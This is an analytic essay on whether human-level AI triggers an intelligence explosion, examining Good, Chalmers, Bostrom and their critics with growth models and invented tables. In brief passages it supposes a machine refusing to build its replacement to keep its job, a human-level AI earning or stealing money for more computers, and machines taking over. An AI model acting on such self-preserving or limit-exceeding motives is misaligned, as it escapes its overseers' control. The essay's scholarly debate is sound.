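# Does an intelligence explosion follow human-level AI? The arguments of Good and Bostrom and the objection that no evidence supports them

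## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next, until machines far exceed human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI at the human level would lead quickly to AI far above it, and that the time in which people could keep pace "will likely be brief". Critics reply that machines may well overtake people, but that no evidence shows anything special happening at human level, and nobody has given a good reason to think that machines would then quickly pull far ahead.

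AI companies have since begun to hand parts of their own research to AI, and the question has become practical. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude from preliminary and partly mixed evidence that an explosion is possible. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both conclusions are weaker than Bostrom's. In his contribution to Edge's *WHAT WILL CHANGE EVERYTHING?* (2009), he expected the step from human level to superintelligence to take much less time than reaching human level, however long that took.

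### What "human level" means

Human-level AI is AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". That definition is fairly clear, but "human level" is harder to define because people differ from one another and any one machine is good at some things and bad at others.

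The AI researcher Toby Walsh, a critic of the intelligence explosion argument, asks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) whether a machine has to exceed a person of average intelligence or the smartest person who ever lived before the explosion begins. Authors have answered very differently, so two forecasters who both write "human-level AI by 2030" may have quite different machines in mind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Leaders of the AI company Anthropic have forecast more capable machines. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted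 "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and its co-founder Jack Clark expected AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many disciplines.

A machine need not meet these standards in a fixed order. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues built, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. That total is now old, but the unevenness still matters because a machine could reach the Nobel standard in one field while falling short of an educated adult in another.

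AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by a research group that studies the future of AI, says people usually imagine the feedback behind an intelligence explosion starting when AI reaches human level at some tasks, such as AI development. According to the review, this may happen well before anyone recognizes AI as human-level in general. The review also explains why general human-level AI may come late. To replace a person at a job, a machine needs at least the minimum level of every skill the job demands, and by then it will probably be far better than people at several of them. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for all conditions may be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles.

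For an intelligence explosion, AI's ability at AI research matters most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), uses the term "R&D automatability" for the level at which AI can by itself make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A critic can deny that general human level is a tipping point without strictly contradicting a proponent who thinks that R&D automatability is one. Much of the older debate did not separate the two levels.

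### A jump, a faster pace and an explosion

Writers on the subject often run together three claims about what might happen near human level.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress far above what the past trend predicted. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. In 2007, for instance, computer chess made a jump equal to a little over five years of progress.

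Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, with or without a jump. The rate may rise once and then settle. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) considers a case in which AI's only effect is to make AI research ten times faster. Each year would then bring a decade of ordinary progress. Ord thinks even this would be dangerous, but the curve of progress would keep the same shape over a shorter time.

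An intelligence explosion requires the rate of AI progress to keep rising because of AI's own contribution. A feedback loop alone is not enough. Better computer chips help engineers design better chips, but people don't call that an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even though human labor, computing power for training and every other outside input stay fixed.

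The invented figures below show the differences. Each row gives the yearly growth of some measure of AI ability that starts at 100.

| Invented case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 177 |
| Discontinuity | 10% | 10% | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 258 |
| Acceleration | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 251 |
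| Explosion | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 396 |

In the discontinuity row, year 3 brings almost five years of ordinary progress, and then the old pace returns. In the acceleration row, the pace doubles and stays there, and no single year stands out. The explosion row has no sudden leap either, since each year is only somewhat faster than the one before. For this reason, AI Impacts does not count an explosion as a discontinuity in the strict sense, though a fast enough one would feel much like a jump to the people living through it. An explosion always contains acceleration, but its pace keeps rising instead of settling at a new level.

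Discontinuity and acceleration end at nearly the same level, 258 and 251, so an observer who saw only the start and the end could not tell which had happened. The explosion row shows an intelligence explosion only if AI's own work produced the figures. A company might get the same figures for six years by buying far more computing power each year, but the growth would slow when the money ran out.

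Definitions of the explosion also vary. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, though they admit that pinning this down is "tricky". Cunningham and colleagues use the word only for a mathematical extreme in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds computing power and human labor fixed and asks whether each 1% improvement in AI technology keeps raising the growth rate by at least some minimum percentage, however far the technology has already come. That condition excludes both a temporary burst and a rise that levels off at a new constant rate. A speed-up that reached tenfold and then stopped rising could meet Chan and colleagues' definition but would fail the other two. The related term "recursive self-improvement" is used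 even less consistently. METR's researchers found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for growth faster than exponential, and others for research that AI carries out fully autonomously.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period: 1, 2, 3, 4. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period: 1, 2, 4, 8. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date.

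Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years.

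One equation covers all three shapes. Let A be the ability of AI systems, and let its rate of change be

dA/dt = kAᵖ

where k is a constant and p expresses how strongly present ability feeds further growth. With p = 0 ability has no influence on its own growth, and the result is linear. With p = 1 growth is proportional to ability, which gives an exponential. Any p above 1 gives a hyperbola. Walsh illustrates the gap with two functions of time, 2ᵗ and 1/(1 − t). Both start at 1 when t = 0. At t = 0.99 the exponential has not quite reached 2 and the hyperbola stands at 100; at t = 1 the hyperbola has no finite value.

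Exponential growth can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Most authors have therefore modeled an intelligence explosion with growth that is faster than exponential. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

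Few people, if any, expect a real machine to become infinitely intelligent. Proponents treat the hyperbola as a good description of some stretch of the process before limits set in, as they would an exponential curve for bacteria in a dish. It is hard to know how long that stretch will last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population did grow very fast, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A period of rapid growth, even hyperbolic growth, is therefore poor evidence that the growth will continue over several orders of magnitude, as an intelligence explosion requires.

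Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility the simple equation does not show. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on forever, it would eventually overtake any exponential but remain finite on every date. (The explosion row of the table follows this pattern by the year, so it would not count as an explosion for Cunningham and colleagues or for Tadepalli.) Ord thinks growth of this general kind is more likely than the hyperbolic kind, because each trip around the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Someone, or some machine, has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Only finitely many rounds fit before any given date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and today a large training run can take three months or more. An objection to infinite growth therefore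 leaves much of the original worry unanswered. To refute the broader claim, a critic has to show that the growth rate would stop rising early or would never rise much.

The claim that AI progress is accelerating also means little unless it specifies a scale. Exponential growth accelerates when measured in points gained each year but is steady when measured as a percentage, and Walsh points out that it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially.

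### What the evidence would have to show

Critics of the intelligence explosion can accept that superhuman AI is possible. Walsh expected it within 30 or 40 years but still thought an explosion improbable. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts the growth that is assumed to follow. On the other side, Bostrom conceded in 2000 that further improvements might become harder once researchers had made the easy ones, and saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go". The two sides disagree about how strongly the available reasons support an explosion.

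Those reasons come from several sources. The history of technology shows how often progress has jumped, and human evolution is one case of intelligence rising to the human level. Economists have estimated whether research gets harder as a field advances. Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do from year to year, AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs, and surveys and forecasts record what informed people expect.

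A good test would track both the share of AI research done by AI and the pace of AI progress after adjusting for growth in staff and computing power. The share alone can mislead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. If research is getting harder, companies could automate much of it without speeding up progress. Judging the critics' claim about human level would also require measuring the pace before and after AI reaches that level, on a scale chosen beforehand.

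Much of the necessary data is internal to the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing (how much less computing power a given ability requires each year), how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Even complete figures would leave some doubt. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards infinity, because a later slowdown or speed-up can reverse the outcome. He still counts rising returns as evidence for an explosion and falling returns as evidence against one, and he suggests that regulators require the leading companies to report their generation times.

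## Good's argument of 1965

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War. James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war, and that the two men discussed intelligent machines there. IBM later asked Good to assess the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network that learned to recognize simple visual patterns. Good came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

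*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which introduced most later readers to the intelligence explosion, is mainly about the brain. Good discusses the explosion only in a few paragraphs near the start and a sentence or two in the conclusions. He builds on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to an "assembly" of neurons that become active together, and adds smaller groups called subassemblies. These stay active for a while after the assembly has fired and make related assemblies more likely to fire next. Good uses them to explain how people recall facts and why they remember a sentence's meaning long after forgetting its wording. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that worked in a partly similar way.

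### The steps of the argument

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity (by definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
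5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat observes that writers who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso about docility. The proviso concerns whether people would benefit from the explosion, not whether one would happen. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

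Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In an earlier book chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978. The century ended without such a machine. This counts against his timing but not against the five steps of his argument, which concern what would follow if the machine existed.

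"Even better machines" is slightly ambiguous, because Good does not say what they would be better than. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any people can design. If people designed the first machine, it is one of the machines people can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

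Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. None of the five steps implies that something special happens when a machine reaches human level, and critics who attribute such a threshold to this argument are attacking a later version, such as Bostrom's. The high starting point also makes the conclusion that human intelligence would be left behind less striking than it sounds, because the machine has surpassed human intelligence before it designs anything.

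Good did guess at the cost of going beyond a human-level machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In his 1962 chapter, he similarly suggests that the main difficulty is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that cost. Good does not use these guesses in his 1965 argument, which starts from an ultraintelligent machine.

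### What the argument leaves out

To get from "could design even better machines" to an explosion, Good needs three premises that he does not state. Each new machine must improve on the last by enough, the improvements must come soon enough, and nothing else must hold the process back.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the gains, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and designs a successor with an ability of 110. The table shows the ability of later generations if each gain is half the previous one, equal to it, or 1.2 times as large.

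| Generation | Each gain half the last | Equal gains | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 122 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 136 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | just under 120 | 300 | 1,967 |

If each gain is half the last, the gains add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20, so ability never passes 120. Equal gains produce steady growth. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, growth keeps accelerating. Yet in all three columns every machine designs a better one, as Good says it could. His third step is therefore compatible with an explosion, steady progress, or a process that almost stops after a few rounds.

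Shrinking gains do not always stop the process so early. If each gain is a fraction q of the last, with q below 1, the total gain is 10/(1 − q). Starting from 100, the ceiling is 200 with q = 0.9 and 1,100 with q = 0.99. Gains that shrink as 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on would eventually raise ability past any level, but it would take more than 12,000 generations to pass 200. Both critics and defenders of Good therefore have to show how quickly the gains shrink.

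The table doesn't show how long each generation takes. If each took ten years, reaching 360 would take a century even in the fastest column, and few people would call that an explosion. If each generation took half as long as the one before, even equal gains per generation would pass any level within a fixed period, as in Solomonoff's example of ever faster computers. Chalmers treats growing intelligence and growing speed as independent, since either could happen without the other.

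Good considers whether a machine might refuse to design its replacement because it did not want to lose its job. He answers that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. An intelligence explosion also faces physical obstacles. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that machines would have to manufacture the better computers they designed, and that the laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of matter can do. He thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that there is room for enormous change, but accepts that engineering difficulties could end the process much sooner.

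An argument with the same form as Good's can lead to an absurd conclusion. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to commentators, Chalmers recounts one that a teacher put to him at a discussion in Berkeley. A "superteacher" is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that we may be unable to train a superteacher. He adds that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain may shrink the gains. A defender of Good can say that machine design is different in these respects, but would need evidence about machine design to support this.

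### Good's evidence for "unquestionably"

Good supports the word "unquestionably" with three references, all to his own writing: a book review of 1951, a report for IBM of 1959 and the chapter of 1962. In the report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he writes that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur". In the 1962 chapter he also uses "unquestionably", but about an "explosive development in science", by which he means progress far faster than any science has ever made. He cites the review and the report there. Neither passage contains a measurement, or even a rough estimate, of how much each generation of machines would add to the next.

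Elsewhere in the 1962 chapter Good is less certain, conceding that his expectations may be wrong and that machine intelligence may have a ceiling below the level of gifted people, though he regards it as "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In a note he considers whether a brain, real or artificial, with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organize, just as a company or a country can grow too large. He thinks there are better explanations for why people are not more intelligent, for example that a larger head would make them top-heavy. An editor comments in the same chapter that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. If improving an ultraintelligent machine were one of those problems, the explosion would stall.

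Good's case for the explosion supports no claim stronger than "odds on," which is a reasonable way to describe a bet. He was open about the whole paper being speculative, and argued that any endeavor needs the most speculation in its early stages. But his references give no independent reason to expect growing gains instead of shrinking ones.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers tried to supply the missing reason. He starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its designers and calls the difference δ (delta). That machine designs a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the successor does the same, and after enough rounds the result is superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as being at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and by defeaters he means disasters,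 a lack of interest in building the next machine, or deliberate prevention.

Each round depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". In the example above, the thesis means that a first gain of 10% leads to further gains of 10%. Ability then goes from 100 to 110, 121 and 133, and is more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. Without the thesis, the gains can shrink each time. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Ability would then level off at about 121.

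Chalmers notes that the thesis needs to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Another ability, such as programming, could take its place, as long as better programmers can create systems that program better still. An explosion in programming would matter to the rest of the world only if other abilities rose with it.

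His evidence for the thesis is brief. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to produce many intellectual breakthroughs, which would make the next increase well over 10%. As an example, he compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance".

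Thorstad makes two objections to this example. The first is that it is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that small differences in ability will keep having large effects through dozens of generations of machines. Skeptics can accept the large early effects and still expect the gains to shrink, as they do in many fields of research.

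Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but could not have designed a computer. The example still fails if design skill replaces intelligence throughout, as Chalmers allows, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything and so are not an example of design skill passing from one generation to the next. Turing's achievements are also a good reason to think that the gap between him and an average person was very large rather than small.

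Both objections succeed against the Turing example, but they do not show that the proportionality thesis is false. The version based on programming ability does not confuse intelligence with design, but it still needs evidence that better programmers produce proportionately better programmers over many rounds. The Turing example provides no such evidence, because Turing was human and his machines could not program.

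Chalmers's 2012 paper appeared twelve years before Thorstad's article, but it comes closest to answering him in a reply to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit, as in the column of halving gains. Chalmers answers that his definitions rule out such a series, because each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether a machine that much better will exist at every step. Chalmers accepts that this can be questioned. He calls the proportionality thesis "the key issue", says its truth depends on difficult questions about what kinds of intelligence are possible, and regrets that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

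He also argues that if machines turn out to be close to the limits of intelligence, greater speed and greater numbers might still have almost the same effect. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years. It would have to work about 158 million times as fast as the project, and it would transform the world. By the definitions in Chalmers's first paper, however, thinking faster does not count as being more intelligent, so this argument does not support Good's claim that each machine would design a more intelligent one.

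## Bostrom's version and its assumptions

Good began with a machine already far above human level, while Bostrom begins at human level and argues that machines would soon surpass it. He bases this argument on the trend in computer hardware in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which he wrote in 2000 and published in the journal *Futures* in 2003. Computing power had doubled every eighteen months to two years for half a century. If that continued after the first human-level machine, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years, since seven doublings multiply speed by 128. Better software would probably shorten the wait. Owners could also copy the machine for little more than the cost of the hardware.

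This argument needs only Moore's law to continue, not machines that design machines. Bostrom discusses that feedback separately, as other authors' speculation, and he saw no clear way to predict its course. But his own argument mainly supports a gain in speed, and fourteen years is not especially fast. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, he reduces the article to three claims: machines have a substantial probability of outsmarting people within 50 years, the consequences would be immense, and the possibility therefore deserves serious attention. None of them concerns the time from human level to superintelligence. His only detailed argument that this time would be short is in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*.

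### Baselines, crossover and takeoff

Bostrom separates how long it will take to reach human level from how long it will then take to go far beyond it. A person can be very unsure about the first and still have a firm view of the second. Bostrom calls the passage from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. It starts when a machine matches the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and tools available in developed countries. It ends when a machine is vastly above the "civilization baseline", the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both baselines at their 2014 values.

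During the takeoff, a system may pass what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom adds in an endnote that this may happen gradually, as the system overtakes its researchers at one kind of task after another. Unlike the baselines, which are fixed, the crossover depends on how much outside help the system gets. If people and other AI systems are also improving, a machine could exceed the abilities of humanity in 2014 and still get most of its improvement from others.

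Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Governments would have time to negotiate treaties and train new experts in a slow takeoff, but the outcome of a fast one would depend entirely on preparations people had already made.

Bostrom admits that a fast takeoff may sound fanciful. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, so the base rate for a change this large happening at moderate or fast speed is "zero: it lacks precedent outside myth and religion". He still concludes that a takeoff, if it happens, will probably be explosive, though he does not rule out a slow one. He doesn't return to the base rate in the chapter, which is a weakness. People have often had good reasons to expect a technology to advance explosively,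 and if none of those expectations came true on this scale, we should be less confident the next time the reasons seem good. Bostrom's case therefore depends on showing that AI near human level differs from earlier technologies.

### The equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour from a gifted engineer counts for more than an hour from a poor one. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one point. If a project applies 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 20 units, the system gains 5 points a month. It would gain 10 if the effort doubled or the recalcitrance halved.

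Bostrom calls the equation qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its three quantities. Unless they are measured separately, recalcitrance is just effort divided by progress, and no observation could contradict the equation. The equation is still useful for sorting arguments, because anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to predict a great deal of effort, low recalcitrance, or both.

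Recalcitrance can rise or fall as a system improves. It often rises, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. Bostrom compares falling recalcitrance to the end of a jigsaw puzzle, when few pieces remain and each is easier to place. He expects most ways of raising intelligence without machines to be hard. For example, he estimates that the enormous effort people put into making organizations work better raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He thinks recalcitrance could be much lower for machines at human level.

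### Why progress might get easier near human level

One possible route to human-level AI is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a scanned human brain. Scanning the brain and interpreting the images would be very difficult, but with a working simulation, programmers could make improvements by editing software, for example by adding neurons to one region and observing the effect. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to drop sharply once the simulation is running and to rise again when the easy gains run out.

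Bostrom suggests that AI built in other ways might lack only one insight, and that finding it could take the system from below human level to far above it in a single step. The same could be true of any stalled project, but large projects seldom turn out to have been one idea short of success. Bostrom gives no reason to expect it of AI in particular.

His next example contains an explicit threshold effect, a large change in results when a smoothly rising quantity passes a particular level. Suppose an AI system has one part with specialized methods for particular kinds of problem and another that reasons generally, and the system always uses the better answer. In invented numbers, the specialized part's performance stays at 50, while the general part's starts at 20 and gains 10 a month. The whole system stays at 50 for the first three months, then rises to 60, 70 and 80 over the next three.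 Recalcitrance seems to have dropped suddenly, although the effort has not changed.

The mechanism is sound, and something like it could well happen. But the threshold is wherever general reasoning first beats the specialized methods, which could be far below or far above human level. The system also improves no faster after the threshold than its general part did before, so researchers who tested that part separately would have seen the rise coming. The example shows how steady progress can look sudden, but it gives no reason to expect the underlying progress to speed up.

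The same is true of an argument that Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, might be almost indistinguishable on a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible mind. An AI system that improved steadily would then seem stupid for years and pass through the whole human range in perhaps a month. The history of game-playing programs offers a partial test of whether the human range is that narrow. Even if it is, the argument shows only that machines would not stay inside it for long, not that their progress would speed up.

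Bostrom's two remaining reasons do concern faster progress. Both involve what he calls an overhang, a stock of resources that a system can suddenly exploit once it is capable enough.

Unread text is one such stock. In 2014 the program TextRunner could extract simple facts from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person does. Bostrom imagines a descendant that reads as fast as TextRunner and understands as much as a ten-year-old. It thinks faster than an adult and remembers more, but knows far less, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it reads the entire Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent, although nobody has improved its algorithms.

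The other is computing power. Doubling the money spent on computers doubles the number of copies of a program that can run. If human-level software ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware, and custom-made chips might increase computing power by another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom also considers an overhang of algorithms that people have already designed but cannot yet use, though he thinks this less likely. His example is neural networks, which researchers shelved because they needed too much computing power and returned to when graphics processors made them practical to run.

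An overhang provides a one-time gain, since a machine that has read the library cannot get the same benefit by reading it again. Using up a large overhang would therefore produce a sudden jump, but progress would keep accelerating only if the machine had by then become good enough to drive its own improvement.

### Whether the overhangs would still be there

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in a 2014 commentary on the chapter that developers would probably have used up both the internet's text and the available hardware before any machine reached human level. The obvious way for a machine to learn to read is to read a great deal, so one that understood text as well as a person would already have read most of the internet. If more hardware is cheap and improves a system, its developers should have bought it long before. Exploiting either resource doesn't seem to require human-level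 intelligence. Bostrom's example works only if AI reaches human level before developers have made these easy gains.

One reply is that a system might be unable to use the resources until late in its development. Perhaps machines below some level of ability cannot really read, so the text is useless to them until they reach that level. This could be true, but it replaces one unexplained jump with another, because it doesn't explain why the ability to read would arrive suddenly. Another reply is that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more computers. That might matter a lot to a small group of programmers, but much less to a project that already had a government's budget.

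The development of language models has largely borne out Grace's argument about text. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, and the models learn to read from that training. No model understood text as well as a ten-year-old before it had trained on this large body of text. Thorstad also accepts that developers have moved to larger datasets and that this improves their systems. A machine that reaches human level in this way will have learned from most public text well beforehand.

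The reply still holds in part, because a better model may learn more from pages that an earlier one has already processed. Private records and other material outside the training data might also become useful at a late stage. But these gains would be gradual unless the models' understanding improved suddenly.

Grace's argument is weaker on hardware. Leading AI companies already use so much computing power that none could multiply its supply a thousandfold for a million dollars. Bostrom foresaw this possibility and counted it among his reasons for not excluding a slow takeoff. But training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same computers can run a great many copies at once. Bostrom notes, though, that extra minds help most with work that divides easily into parallel tasks, and that they have to coordinate to help much with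 anything else.

### Why effort should rise

Bostrom also expects the effort put into improving the system to grow, so he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance stays constant or rises slightly. That effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the part of the rest of the world's work that benefits the project.

At first, people supply nearly all the effort. A machine that reaches human level will attract money, researchers and computing power, especially if its success surprises the world. Bostrom mentions the Manhattan Project, which brought a large share of the world's best physicists to one laboratory. After the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and every gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance is constant, the system's ability grows exponentially. Bostrom suggests that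 it could double in seconds in some scenarios if the improvements are changes to software, but he does not calculate a doubling time.

Grace thought this half of the argument was incomplete for the period before the crossover. People may well put more effort into a promising machine, but that effort must either produce explosive growth itself or quickly bring the system to the crossover, and the chapter does not estimate how far away the crossover is. Her example suggests it could be a long way off. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then arrives only about 0.05% faster. To get strong feedback, Google would need products that did a large part of its employees' work.

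She also made a rough check of whether more funding speeds up a technology's progress. Public funding for renewable energy research in the OECD countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis. She compared it with several measures of progress in renewable energy and found surprisingly little relationship; some of the progress curves were almost straight. Grace did not investigate further, and a single field with long delays between research and results cannot settle the question. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a sudden increase in investment would make AI progress much faster.

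The search engine example is weaker now that AI systems can write code and run experiments, because they contribute to the work that improves them. Grace's underlying question remains, and answering it requires measuring how much of AI research these systems can do.

### The model in Box 4

Bostrom illustrates the feedback with a small mathematical model in Box 4 of the chapter. Suppose that before the crossover people supply constant effort and the system's ability doubles every 18 months. The same effort then adds more and more ability, so by Bostrom's equation recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, where I is the system's ability. Each time ability doubles, the next unit takes half as much effort.

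Let I equal 1 at the crossover, when the system contributes as much as everyone else together. If the system puts all its ability into improving itself and recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way, then

dI/dt = c(1 + I)I, with c = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month.

Inside the brackets, the 1 is the constant effort of people and the I is the effort of the system. The final I comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I. Bostrom writes the equation in slightly different units, but it describes the same growth. Its solution is

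I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

where t is the number of months since the crossover. Setting I = 2 gives t = 7.5, so the first doubling takes seven and a half months. The next three take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. At t = 18 the right-hand side equals 1, and no finite value of I satisfies the equation. These results agree with the figures from Bostrom's model given earlier, except that a thousandfold increase takes 17.97 months instead of 17.9.

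The result depends heavily on what happens to recalcitrance. The table changes only that assumption. Ability starts at 1 in every row.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Month 18, people's effort only | Month 6, with feedback | Month 12, with feedback | Month 18, with feedback | Time to reach 1,000, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's case) | 2 | 1.70 | 3.85 | infinite | 17.97 months |
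| Stays constant | 1.69 | 1.52 | 2.17 | 3 | about 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1.54 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 2.15 | about 2,150 years |

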